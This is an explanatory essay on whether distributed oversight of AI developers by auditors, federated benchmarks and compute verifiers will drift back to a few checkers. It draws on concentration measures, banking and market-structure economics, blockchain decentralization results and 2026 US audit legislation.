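# Will distributed AI oversight recentralize?

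## What distributed AI oversight is and how concentration is measured

Under distributed oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), several independent parties check AI developers, and no single party has the final word. These parties may be audit firms, research groups, hospitals that test a medical model on their own records, or governments that monitor one another's data centres. A *checker* is any outside party that audits, evaluates or verifies. A *relying party* is whoever acts on a checker's findings, whether a government, an insurer, a customer, a rival or the public.

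*Recentralization* happens when a system designed for many independent parties comes to depend on one or a few. For example, anyone may run an email server, but fighting spam has made this so burdensome that many people leave it to a large provider, as Nottingham describes in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*. The provider becomes an *intermediary*, a party whose judgement or service others rely on instead of checking for themselves. Would AI oversight go the same way, and would that be bad?

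People propose distributed oversight because they do not trust any single checker enough to rely on it alone, perhaps because a developer could buy it or because it answers to a rival government. If everyone ends up waiting for one checker's verdict anyway, the scheme has failed in its purpose. It may also have done harm, because a regulator who sees ten names on a list may not make the allowances they could make if they knew that only one inspector had looked at the model.

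### Three families of proposal

The most familiar proposals call for many auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a field of private audit organisations, both for-profit and non-profit, with deep and secure access to non-public information from the companies that build the most capable models. Some related proposals would have governments license such organisations. The aim is to stop companies from "grading their own homework" without leaving the whole task to governments, which may lack the staff and speed. Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of auditors partly because it makes a single point of failure less likely. They also worry about capture, in which an auditor comes to serve the company it audits, and they ask policymakers to watch for concentration and bring in new entrants if it appears.

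Federated evaluation means running a shared test at many sites, so that data or models stay with their owners and only results are pooled. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, used this method to test 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. The hospitals ran the models on site, so patient records never had to leave, and each site decided whether to release its scores. This avoids creating a central store of sensitive data that could be stolen or carelessly exposed. Testing at many sites also helps detect models that perform well on one hospital's patients but badly on others'.

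Multi-party compute verification lets several parties who distrust each other confirm what work AI chips have done. "Compute" is the processing power that AI needs. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the task is for whoever runs a computing cluster to prove to a verifier that no undeclared workload ran on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that states hesitate to restrain their own developers without good evidence that competitors are doing the same, and that ideally a trusted third party would inspect everyone and report only whether each state had complied. It proposes building mechanisms into the chips themselves to do that third party's job.

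Some people who work on verification think it risks recentralization. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six separate sources of evidence that states could build up, and warns that verification without adequate restraint could "centralize information and power". It suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action as one safeguard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that an international regime would probably benefit from having the chips in fewer places. That would concentrate the chips being inspected, but many parties could still inspect them.

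Distributed oversight differs from decentralized AI, in which the AI systems themselves run on computers that no single party controls. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, argue that such systems can leave regulators with nobody to hold responsible, or with somebody who has no power to switch the system off. In distributed oversight, by contrast, there is usually a known developer, and several parties monitor it. Both approaches have difficulty keeping control from concentrating. Singh, Lu and colleagues, in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, object to central coordinators because they concentrate control over access, but propose "a network of resource-rich super-nodes" to keep out bad actors.

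### The layers of oversight

Oversight needs at least five functions, or *layers*. Each can be performed by one party or by many, so a scheme can be distributed in some layers and concentrated in others.

| Layer | What it settles | How one party could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who gets to see the model, the staff and the records | The developer picks whom to let in |
| Testing | Who runs the tests and gathers evidence | Only one group has the skill or equipment |
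| Judging | Who decides what the evidence means | One body issues the verdict that counts |
| Funding | Who pays for the work | One donor, agency or company supports every checker |
| Recognition | Whose findings relying parties accept | One body accredits checkers and can strike them off |

MedPerf shows how control can be concentrated even when testing is widely distributed. Each hospital in the federation holds its own data and runs the test itself. But a benchmark committee writes the test and approves each participating model and dataset, and the platform's administrator must approve the benchmark before anyone can use it. A server keeps the register of participants and the record of results. The 32 testers therefore depended on a few gatekeepers. Somebody has to make sure that all the sites run the same test, and nothing in the account by Karargyris and colleagues suggests that anyone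 abused the position. Still, a person who wanted to keep a model out of the results would approach the committee rather than the hospitals.

The audit proposal is similar. Alongside the broad pool of auditors, Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with the power to revoke accreditation. It is meant to keep standards up across the pool, and it would put much of the recognition layer in one place. Compute verification needs such an institution too. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international AI agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and technical mechanisms for checking. A chip or sensor that every party trusts would supply only the mechanisms, so the institution would still have to decide whether an odd reading was a breach.

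Older industries divide the layers in different ways. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine auditing regimes and split each audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, they found public bodies heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. Nottingham, writing about the Internet, warns that efforts to decentralize often end up "merely shifting centralization to a different place", such as governance or implementation. Anyone who claims that an oversight scheme is distributed should therefore specify which layer they mean.

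### Two measures of concentration

The Herfindahl index (HHI), which competition authorities use, is one measure of concentration within a layer. It is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares, in percentage points, and ranges from near zero for many small firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, describes a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

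The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of parties that together control a system, usually by holding more than half of it. Srinivasan and Lee proposed it in *Quantifying Decentralization* as a measure for blockchains, the shared ledgers behind Bitcoin and similar currencies. To find it, one adds up the parties' shares, starting with the largest, and counts how many it takes to pass 50 percent. A low coefficient means that control is concentrated.

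Suppose four checkers carry out all the audits in a country, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. An investigator then discovers that one foundation funds the first and the third, and decides to count them as a single party.

| How one counts | Shares (%) | Herfindahl index | Nakamoto coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate checkers | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000 | 2 |
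| First and third as one | 60, 30, 10 | 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600 | 1 |

The number of parties needed for a majority has fallen from two to one only because we changed who counts as a separate party. Nobody has merged, and no audit has changed hands.

Researchers who measure blockchains know this problem well, but most of the studies that Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *SoK: Measuring Blockchain Decentralization* did not try to group accounts under the person or firm behind them. These studies probably overstated how decentralized the systems were. The worst case is a *Sybil attack*, in which one party deliberately poses as many so that a system looks more distributed than it is. A developer that secretly set up three "independent" evaluators would be mounting one. The shared foundation in the example need not have deceived anybody, but it inflates the count in the same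 way. Ovezik and colleagues also found that in blockchains like Bitcoin the number of participants did not track how evenly they shared power, which is a reason to distrust any claim that rests on a headcount of auditors.

Srinivasan and Lee also proposed a measure that suits oversight better than either number alone. They listed the essential parts of a blockchain, calculated the coefficient for each, and took the lowest as the figure for the whole system. On their data from July 2017, both Bitcoin and Ethereum scored 1, because most users of each ran a single program. *SoK: A Stratified Approach to Blockchain Decentralization* (Ovezik, Karakostas and Kiayias, 2022) uses the same idea in a pass-or-fail test. A system fails if one legal person controls enough of any one layer to break a property that the system should guarantee. Under either rule, an oversight scheme with ten equal testers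 and one funder would score 1 or fail, provided that the funder could distort or stop the work. Whether the funder could do so takes some investigation, because a donor who cannot withdraw an endowment has much less power than one who gives a yearly grant.

These measures need care when applied to checkers instead of markets and ledgers. With equal shares, the index is 10,000 divided by the number of parties, so even five equal auditors score 2,000, which is "highly concentrated" by the American standard. That label may be too harsh for a young and specialised trade. It is also unclear whether to measure shares by audits completed, money received or models covered, each of which would give a different answer. A firm with a small share may still be the only one competent to test for biological weapons risk. Half is also not always the right threshold, because some rules let any one checker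 block a model's release, whatever its share.

### Few, dependent and captured checkers

Both measures concern how few checkers there are. People often confuse this with dependence and capture, which can occur even when there are many checkers and which adding more will not necessarily fix.

Checkers are *dependent* when they make the same mistakes. They may be separate organisations with separate owners and still use the same test set, the same training or the same AI model to read the results. Statisticians have a formula for what this costs. If *n* checkers have errors with an average correlation of ρ (zero when their mistakes are unrelated, one when they always err together), they are worth

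n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ and stops there. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand checkers are worth barely two.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors of AI judges overlap. Nine models from seven developers' families decided, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Majority voting scored 72.0 percent, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model and roughly 94 percent expected from a panel of equally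 good judges with independent errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports similar dependence on a shopping-catalogue task, where 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel outperformed each of its members.

Neither concentration measure would have caused much concern, since nine judges with equal votes have a Herfindahl index of 1,111 and a Nakamoto coefficient of 5. The judges were AI models labelling text, and human audit teams may well differ from one another more than language models do. But auditors increasingly use AI to do their checking, and those who pick the same model share its blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, show why hiring more of them would not solve this problem. If a shared component hides a given fault from every auditor with probability 0.2, and each auditor otherwise misses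 it with probability 0.3, one auditor lets the fault through 44 percent of the time and three let it through about 22 percent of the time. Adding more auditors who share the component cannot bring the figure below 20 percent, but adding one who does not share it might.

A *captured* checker may see the fault and keep quiet. Brundage and colleagues note that a rule against paying for favourable results does not remove the pressure to do so, because an auditor may still suspect that future work or continued access depends on pleasing the client. Ten firms competing for the same few clients could all feel that pressure, while a single inspector with secure public funding might not. Ghanem and Al-Bander separately grade an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, what the auditor shares with the system under audit, and whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence. The overall grade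 is the lowest of the three, so a wholly independent owner cannot make up for a blind spot that the auditor shares with the system.

Having few checkers is therefore not in itself the harm that distributed oversight is meant to prevent. Ovezik, Karakostas and Kiayias call it a common fallacy to treat decentralization as a goal instead of a means, and note that a centralized system can be more secure, depending on the threat. Much of the disagreement about AI oversight is over how far that holds for checkers.

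One view is that a few checkers will end up doing most of the oversight whatever its designers intend, because access, skill and reputation are scarce and those who rely on the checks would rather trust a known name than verify for themselves. The opposing view is that concentration results from particular choices about licensing, payment and access, and that better choices can keep many checkers operating. A third view is that having only a few checkers would be acceptable, and might even work better, as long as they are accountable public bodies.

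## The case that oversight will gather in a few hands

Oversight can become concentrated in a few hands without anybody planning it. Savers hand their money to a bank, most large American cities support only one or two major newspapers, and big companies hire one of four audit firms. In each case, people are acting sensibly in their own interest. If the same pressures act on those who check AI developers, a scheme designed for many checkers will gradually come to rely on a few unless something prevents it. Economists and computer scientists have described several such pressures, though some depend on conditions that AI oversight may not meet.

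### The cost of checking the same thing many times

In 1984, the economist Douglas Diamond explained why people who could each monitor a borrower would rather have a bank do it. *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond 1996) gives a simpler version. A business needs $1 million from 10,000 savers who have $100 each. Monitoring the business costs $200, so if every saver did it, they would spend $2 million to protect a $1 million loan. If nobody monitors it, the savers can protect themselves only by threatening to close the business whenever it pays less than it owes, and sometimes they will close one that was merely unlucky. A bank can monitor the business once for all the savers, but then they have to worry about the bank.

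In general, if *m* parties each pay K to monitor, they spend mK between them. If they appoint a delegate, they pay K once, plus D, the cost of keeping the delegate honest. Monitoring is also worth only so much to them, an amount that Diamond calls S. Delegation pays when

K + D ≤ min(S, mK)

Suppose several insurers want to know whether a new AI model is safe enough to cover. A proper check costs $2 million. Keeping an outside checker honest costs another $3 million, for spot checks and a fee high enough that the checker would not want to lose it. Two insurers would spend less by checking separately, for $4 million, than by sharing an outside checker, for $5 million. Three would save $1 million by sharing, and eight would save $11 million. But if a check were worth less than $5 million to all eight together, they would go without one.

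This is a strong argument against every relying party doing its own checking, but a much weaker one against having several checkers. Eight insurers could hire three rival delegates for $15 million, less than the $16 million that separate checks would cost. But each insurer would prefer somebody else to pay for the additional delegates, a free-rider problem closely related to what blockchain researchers call the verifier's dilemma.

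Diamond's model also favours large delegates over small ones. Savers close the bank if it ever pays them less than it promised, so the banker has a reason to monitor loans even though savers don't watch him. A bank with a single loan gains nothing from this arrangement, because it fails whenever its one borrower falls short. A bank with two loans can use one to cover losses on the other. If each loan has an independent 20 percent chance of going bad, the bank fails only when both do, which happens 4 percent of the time. In Diamond's example, this lowers the interest rate on the loans from 31.25 percent to 18.875 percent. As the bank adds more independent loans, the chance that an honest bank fails approaches zero, and so does D.

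Something similar is true of checkers, because carelessness is easier to tell from bad luck when a checker has many clients. Suppose an honest checker approves a product that later proves dangerous 5 percent of the time, and a careless one does so 15 percent of the time. After 400 products, the honest checker will have about 20 failures and the careless one about 60, a difference that will hardly ever be due to chance. After four products, the honest checker has a 19 percent chance of at least one failure and the careless one a 48 percent chance. One failure is then weak evidence of carelessness, so the relying parties must either punish some honest checkers for bad luck or leave some careless ones unpunished.

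AI oversight looks more like the case with four products. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and they use similar methods, so a fault that a checker misses in one model may well be present in the others. The formula for dependent checkers also applies to dependent developers. If the risks of four developers have a correlation of 0.5, a checker with all four as clients is only as well diversified as one with 1.6 independent clients. Diamond acknowledges both limits in banking, where borrowers tend to get into trouble together and each bank has a limited number of loans.

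Trusting an AI checker may therefore remain expensive however large the checker grows. In Diamond's two-loan example, the banker needs a profit of about $61,000 per loan to have a reason to do $200 worth of monitoring. An AI checker with few clients might need profit margins that look excessive. It would also be harder to discipline than a bank, because savers know at once when a bank has not paid them, while a dangerous flaw in a model may stay hidden for years.

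A checker could get around this by diversifying outside AI. A large audit firm with thousands of other clients risks its reputation with all of them when it signs off on a model. Relying parties might therefore trust it over a small specialist group that understood the model better. Diamond's argument would then favour big established firms, more because of how much they have to lose than because of what they know about AI.

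### Why a bigger market may not help

Growth may not solve the problem, even though more people will pay for checks as AI use spreads, and a larger market should have room for more checkers. The economist John Sutton explained why in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), and Sheldon (2008) goes through the argument step by step in *The Biotechnology Sector*.

Begin with firms that all sell the same thing. Each pays F to enter the market, and cannot get the money back if it leaves, which makes F a *sunk cost*. Customers spend R in total. In a standard model of competition among N firms, each firm gets 1/N of the sales and keeps 1/N of the price as profit, so it earns R/N² before paying for its entry. New firms come in until that profit only just covers F, which gives

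N = √(R/F)

A market four times as large therefore supports twice as many firms.

Suppose firms also compete on quality, and that quality comes mainly from one-time spending, such as research, that adds little to the cost of serving each customer. In a bigger market, the firm that spends the most can spread the expense over more customers and offer a better product at about the same price. Its rivals have to match it or leave, so F rises with R. In the invented figures below, the market quadruples in every row after the first.

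| Total spending by customers | Sunk cost per checker | Number of checkers |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $4 million | 10 |
| $1,600 million | $4 million | 20 |
| $1,600 million | $16 million | 10 |
| $1,600 million | $64 million | 5 |

Berry and Waldfogel (2002), in *Product Quality and Market Size*, tested this by comparing newspapers with restaurants in American cities. A better newspaper needs more and better reporters, whose salaries don't depend on how many copies it sells, while a better restaurant needs better ingredients and more staff for every meal. If Sutton is right, big cities should have many more restaurants than small ones but only a few more newspapers, and their newspapers should be better.

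Berry and Waldfogel found roughly this pattern. A city with twice the population had about twice as many restaurants, but its effective number of newspapers (10,000 divided by the Herfindahl index) was only about 17 percent higher. The average index was 6,922 for newspapers and 162 for restaurants. Even among the 25 largest cities, only New York had three major metropolitan papers. Papers in larger cities were longer, had bigger newsrooms, and won more Pulitzer Prizes per journalist. Comparing industries, Robinson and Chiang (1996) similarly found in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* that concentration can fall lower, and falls faster as the market grows, where firms do not compete through sunk spending.

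Some of the work of checking AI can be reused, which favors large checkers. A group that has built a good test for dangerous biological knowledge, or a secure facility for handling unreleased models, can use it for the next client at little extra cost. Other work has to be redone for each client, such as interviewing staff, reading internal records and working out how a particular company deploys its models. The more oversight depends on this second kind of work, the more room there is for small checkers.

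Financial auditing has both kinds of work, and Sirois, Marmousez and Simunic (2016), in *Proposition d'une nouvelle approche de la relation entre la taille de l'auditeur*, apply Sutton's model to it. They argue that the four largest firms are in an "investment race" over audit technology, which leaves room for only a few at the top. Many smaller firms serve clients who cannot afford a top audit or do not value one. If AI oversight developed the same way, a few firms might audit every frontier developer even if there were many checkers overall.

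But this kind of concentration doesn't necessarily end competition. In *Auditor size and audit quality revisited*, Sirois found American data consistent with a natural oligopoly, a market with room for only a few leading firms. Even so, the largest audit firms' fee premium was smaller in bigger markets, while their lead in quality held steady. Sirois concludes that worries about concentration are warranted but may be overstated.

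Sutton's argument also has an exception: firms can spend heavily on quality without concentrating the market as a whole if they are improving products that are poor substitutes for one another. A group that gets better at testing AI for biological risk will not win many clients from one that tests for cyberattack skills, so each speciality could have its own leader. Oversight as a whole would look varied, but a relying party worried about one risk might still find only one competent checker.

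Regulators can increase or reduce concentration. Sheldon notes that costly approval procedures for genetically modified crops add to sunk costs and so permanently reduce the number of firms. An expensive licence for AI checkers would do the same, even if its purpose was to maintain standards. The crop industry also suggests how quickly oversight could concentrate. In the 1980s the industry consisted largely of small start-ups, but larger companies bought many of them in the 1990s as the cost of competing rose. From 1998, six firms ran more than 80 percent of American trials. Sheldon thinks that Sutton's model fits this history, but does not test it.

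### The pull of a known name

An insurer that relies on a checker usually has no good way to judge the checker's work. The report is technical, much of the evidence is confidential, and most models will cause no disaster even if nobody examined them properly. So the insurer chooses a firm it knows, preferably one that its regulator and shareholders also know. Developers notice this and buy their certificates from that firm. The firm then has more clients, more experience and a longer record, so the next insurer is more likely to choose it. Nottingham describes a similar loop on the Internet, where a dominant provider can use its data to improve its service and keep that data from rivals.

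How far such a loop goes depends on how strongly people prefer the familiar name. In a probability model called Pólya's urn, each new client picks a checker with probability equal to its share of past clients. Two checkers who start with one client each may end up with equal shares, a 90–10 split, or anything in between, depending mostly on early luck, but neither disappears. For one to take nearly all the clients, clients must favour the bigger name by more than its share, as they might if a regulator accepted certificates only from well-known firms. On this account, the winner could also be whoever started first, even if a later arrival did better work.

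There is a more respectable reason for concentration, which is that a checker with more business has more to lose by cheating. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, studies certifiers who can take a bribe to approve a bad product. Buyers discover the truth once they have used the product, and from then on nobody trusts that certifier. Let π be the profit that a certifier makes each year from honest work, B the value to it of the largest bribe on offer, and *d* what a dollar next year is worth today. In essence, the certifier stays honest if

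πd/(1 − d) ≥ B

A certifier that makes $1 million a year and values next year's dollar at 90 cents has future honest profits worth $9 million today, so it will refuse a bribe of $5 million. If three certifiers split the same business equally, each one's future profits are worth only $3 million, and it will accept the bribe. They could become trustworthy again by raising their prices, but a single certifier serving the whole market could stay honest at a lower price and take their clients. Strausz therefore expects price competition among certifiers to end in monopoly. He also finds that honesty sometimes requires a higher price than an ordinary monopolist would charge.

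If this holds for AI, keeping many small checkers in business could make oversight less honest. But Strausz's result depends on buyers discovering the truth quickly, and they may not discover a hidden fault in an AI model until long after the checker has been paid. In his basic model, each producer also sells only once and leaves. AI developers come back every few months with a new model, and there are so few of them that losing one would hurt a checker's business. A checker that wants to protect its future income may then do better by pleasing the developer than by telling the truth. And if everyone has come to depend on a single checker, relying parties may keep using it after a scandal because they have no alternative.

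A monopolist may also disclose very little. The economist Alessandro Lizzeri modelled certifiers who choose how much of their findings to disclose. Under some conditions, a monopolist profits most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade. Competition among certifiers can lead them to disclose everything. For AI, that would mean a report explaining which tests a model had failed, instead of only a pass mark. Anyone choosing between one checker and several therefore has to decide whether the greater danger is that competing certifiers will take bribes to lie, as Strausz's might, or that a monopolist will issue truthful but uninformative certificates.

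Reputation can also set off the spending race that Sutton described. Sheldon notes that Sutton's 1991 analysis was about advertising, which raises perceived quality. When relying parties cannot judge a checker's tests, the checker may gain more from conferences, famous advisers and a polished report than from better tests. The race would still drive out small rivals, but it would not produce better checks, whereas the race among newspapers gives big cities better papers.

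### When anyone can join under any name

A theorem about blockchains comes closest to showing that decentralization is impossible. In *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains*, Kwon, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied systems that anyone can join without proving who they are. Participants maintain the shared ledger on computers called *nodes* and earn rewards that depend on the resources they commit, such as computing power or coins.

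Kwon and colleagues call a system (m, ε, δ)-decentralized if at least *m* participants run nodes and the most powerful has no more than 1 + ε times the power of the participant at the δ-th percentile. If *m* is large and the other two numbers are zero, many people take part and all have equal power, which is full decentralization. They prove that a system will reach the chosen level with probability 1, given enough time, if it meets four conditions:

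1. At least *m* nodes make a profit.
2. Participants do not gain by pooling their resources in so few nodes that fewer than *m* participants are left running them.
3. Participants at or above the δ-th percentile do not gain by running several nodes instead of one.
4. The gap between the richest node and the node at the δ-th percentile shrinks over time until it is within the permitted limit.

These conditions conflict. To narrow the gap between large and small nodes, a designer could pay each node according to the square root of its resources. A node with 100 units would then earn only ten times as much as a node with one unit, so small nodes would grow faster in proportion. But the owner of the 100 units could split them among 100 nodes and collect 100 small rewards. The designer could discourage this by cutting rewards as the number of nodes rises, but then everyone would gain by pooling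 their resources in fewer nodes.

A *Sybil cost* would remove the difficulty. Kwon and colleagues define it as how much more one participant pays to run several nodes than separate owners would pay in total to run the same nodes. To create one, the system must charge a person more for a second node than it charges a newcomer for a first. Making all nodes expensive does not achieve this, since separate owners would pay the high price too. Nobody knew how to charge repeat owners more without checking identities.

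When the Sybil cost is zero and every node makes a profit, only paying strictly in proportion to resources removes both the temptation to split and the temptation to pool. The gap between rich and poor then closes only by luck. Kwon and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the probability of this. Suppose the richest participant starts with 10,000 times the resources of the one at the chosen percentile, and nobody can add more than a tenth of the richest participant's starting resources in one round. The probability that the two ever become equal is below about 1 in 100,000. Real gaps can be wider. In one Bitcoin mining pool, the poorest miner had less than a hundred-millionth of the richest miner's computing power.

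This result does not apply directly to most AI oversight. A government that licenses auditors knows which legal person holds each licence and can refuse a second licence to the same owner. States that inspect one another's data centres know who the other states are. These arrangements can impose a Sybil cost, which is an extra cost for one participant to act as several, and Kwon and colleagues show that full decentralization is possible when that cost is suitable. The theorem is more relevant to open schemes that would pay anonymous participants to find faults in models or to confirm what a computer did.

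Oversight needs much less than equal power among participants. Ten competent checkers could still catch one another's mistakes even if some were much more powerful than others. Kwon and colleagues also considered looser targets that are more likely to be met, under which the richest participant may have 10, 100 or 1,000 times the power of the participant it is compared with.

But somebody has to check identities. Kwon and colleagues describe a conflict between good decentralization and doing without a trusted third party. In AI oversight that third party would probably be the body that accredits checkers, so a scheme could keep many testers only by concentrating part of the recognition layer. The accreditor would also have to detect when one party poses as several. Some blockchains have what Kwon and colleagues call a partial Sybil cost, which participants can avoid by pretending that different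 people run their nodes. A developer could try the same thing with shell companies. Checkers openly funded by one foundation would pass any identity check, even if they all depended on its money.

### Where control reappears

Nottingham started writing about Internet centralization while he was on the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees technical standards. He recalls in *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralisation?* (Nottingham, 2023) being somewhat optimistic at first that standards could prevent it. He lost much of that optimism after looking at how markets work and what companies stand to gain.

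His longer document separates three things that people call centralization. The document is mainly about control, where one party or a small group can observe, capture or charge for the use of a function that others need. Technical centralization means that a system has a single point of failure, such as one cable or server. Political centralization means that one country can decide how everybody gets a service. Engineers can fix technical centralization by adding backups, but that may do nothing about control. An AI evaluator could copy its test system to ten data centres to survive any power cut and still be the only organisation that decides which models pass.

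Engineers often try to limit control through *federation*, in which independent providers follow common rules so that their users can reach one another. Email works this way, as does XMPP, a standard for chat services. But many of the largest services that adopted XMPP do not let their users talk to people on other services, and nobody could make them because technical standards are voluntary. A common format for AI audits could likewise fail to limit control if a large developer or government declined to accept results from auditors outside its own group.

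Distributed consensus, the method behind blockchains, can spread the running of a system over thousands of computers, but people still have to write the software and agree on changes to it. Ethereum's community, for example, had to coordinate to change the system's design to use less energy. Nottingham counts that change as centralized, although most people thought it benign. A network of AI evaluators might likewise vote on every result and still depend on a small committee for its tests, as the hospitals in MedPerf did.

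Where a choke point is unavoidable, Nottingham's remaining option is to put it under a body that represents everyone affected. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers oversees the Internet's naming system this way. Such bodies are hard to set up, and he warns that the interests they govern may capture them. AI developers would have a strong reason to seek influence over a body that accredited their auditors.

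Nottingham does not think all centralization is bad. Internet names work only if everybody looks them up in the same master list, and specialised firms may handle risky work such as card payments better than many small ones would. A central body can also be easier for the public to watch. AI oversight has similar functions. For instance, states trying to account for every advanced chip would need registers that agree with one another. Nottingham is most concerned about centralization that is not widely seen as necessary or beneficial, has no checks on it, or favours parties nobody can displace.

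His case rests on chosen examples, and he does not measure how often decentralized systems stay decentralized. He concludes only that federation makes it possible to have many providers but cannot guarantee it, not that concentration is inevitable. He points out that the failure of one popular cloud provider or large mobile operator can disrupt service for many people. But many cloud providers offer similar services, and most places have several mobile operators, so customers can limit the damage by switching providers or using two at once. The equivalent test for AI oversight is whether an insurer could drop its checker next year, or hire a second one now, without losing access to the model or the approval of its regulator.

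## The case that design can keep many checkers

Rules partly determine whether an insurer can drop its checker or hire a second one. Advocates of plural oversight accept that access, skill and reputation are scarce, but they argue that how scarce they are depends on licences, common formats and the way checkers get their clients, all of which legislators and engineers can choose. Their designs include licensed verifiers who compete for clients, open networks that pay auditors to vote, and shared tests that many sites run for themselves.

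### Licensed verifiers who compete

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, helped develop the idea of a regulatory market, in which governments set goals and private firms compete to make companies meet them. Fathom, a non-profit, promotes a version for AI built on *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to certify that AI developers meet the outcomes it sets.

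Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes how a system with many verifiers would work. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a low enough risk that a model will help somebody build a biological weapon, but does not prescribe the tests. Would-be verifiers apply for a licence. Developers choose a licensed verifier, which examines their models with its own tools. In the voluntary version, a developer that passes gains a mark that customers trust, more legal certainty and easier access to insurance. If a verifier approves dangerous models, the government can take away its licence.

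Verifiers could then compete on price and on the quality of their tests, but not by lowering the standard. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a February 2026 workshop, predicts a "race to the top on evaluations". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes that verifiers can change their methods without waiting for a new law. Freedman and Hadfield add in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that a legal requirement would create a profession. They think research groups such as METR and Apollo Research, along with security and audit firms, already have much of the necessary skill but lack a system that rewards them for using it.

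The design depends on lenient verifiers having a real chance of losing their licences. Suppose a licence is worth $20 million in future profits, and a verifier could earn an extra $3 million by going easy on its clients. Leniency would lose money on average only if the chance of losing the licence were above 15 percent. Revoking licences only after disasters would rarely create that much risk, because most badly tested models will not cause one. The government would have to retest some certified models itself, or pay somebody else to do it.

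The government would also need tests that measure the outcome it cares about. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If the government cannot tell a strict verifier from a lenient one, developers can choose lenient verifiers, and competition will lower standards instead of raising them.

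### What American lawmakers have adopted

Several states passed laws on outside checks of AI in 2026, and a federal bill would go further.

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted | Orders a state commission to study and recommend ways to license IVOs |
| Connecticut pilot | Authorized in May | Lets companies volunteer for checks against outcomes the state sets |
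| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year |
| California SB 813 | Enacted | Asks a state agency to convene groups to write standards for IVOs |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted | Creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone else from selling audits |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July | Would require the largest developers to retain a licensed IVO |

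Fathom describes the Connecticut pilot, and Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* covers the other state laws. None of the provisions they describe caps a checker's share of the work or sets a minimum number of checkers. California's register could still help keep checkers separate, because a state that knows who owns each auditor can notice when auditors that appear unrelated share an owner.

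The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closest to a regulatory market. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, and it was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's page on the bill. A new Under Secretary for AI Security in the Department of Commerce would license the verifiers. Each applicant would submit a plan setting out its tests and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

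The government would set a broad requirement that developers reduce catastrophic risks far enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh them. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will, in certain ways such as helping somebody make a weapon, cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The verifier would send its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, so that the developer could not hold them back.

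A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it could show that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This rule gives verifiers a reason to report problems. But the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. Their main reason to be careful would therefore be the risk of losing their licence.

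The bill does little to keep the number of verifiers high. Its provisions on licensing and verification contain no cap on market share, no minimum number of verifiers, and no requirement that developers change verifiers periodically. The duty to hire a verifier would begin within a year of the first capable one getting its licence, so the system could start with just one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report to it each year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and any barriers to entry, but nobody would have to reduce concentration. The Under Secretary might be able to do so by regulation, since the bill allows any rules reasonably necessary to run the licensing system.

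There would also be very few clients. The duty applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts that group at roughly five companies. If each of the five hired one verifier, with market share measured by number of clients, the Herfindahl index would be at least 2,000, which already counts as highly concentrated. If two verifiers had two clients each and a third had one, it would be 3,600. Revoking a leading verifier's licence would then leave two of the five developers looking for a replacement, so an official might hesitate to do it.

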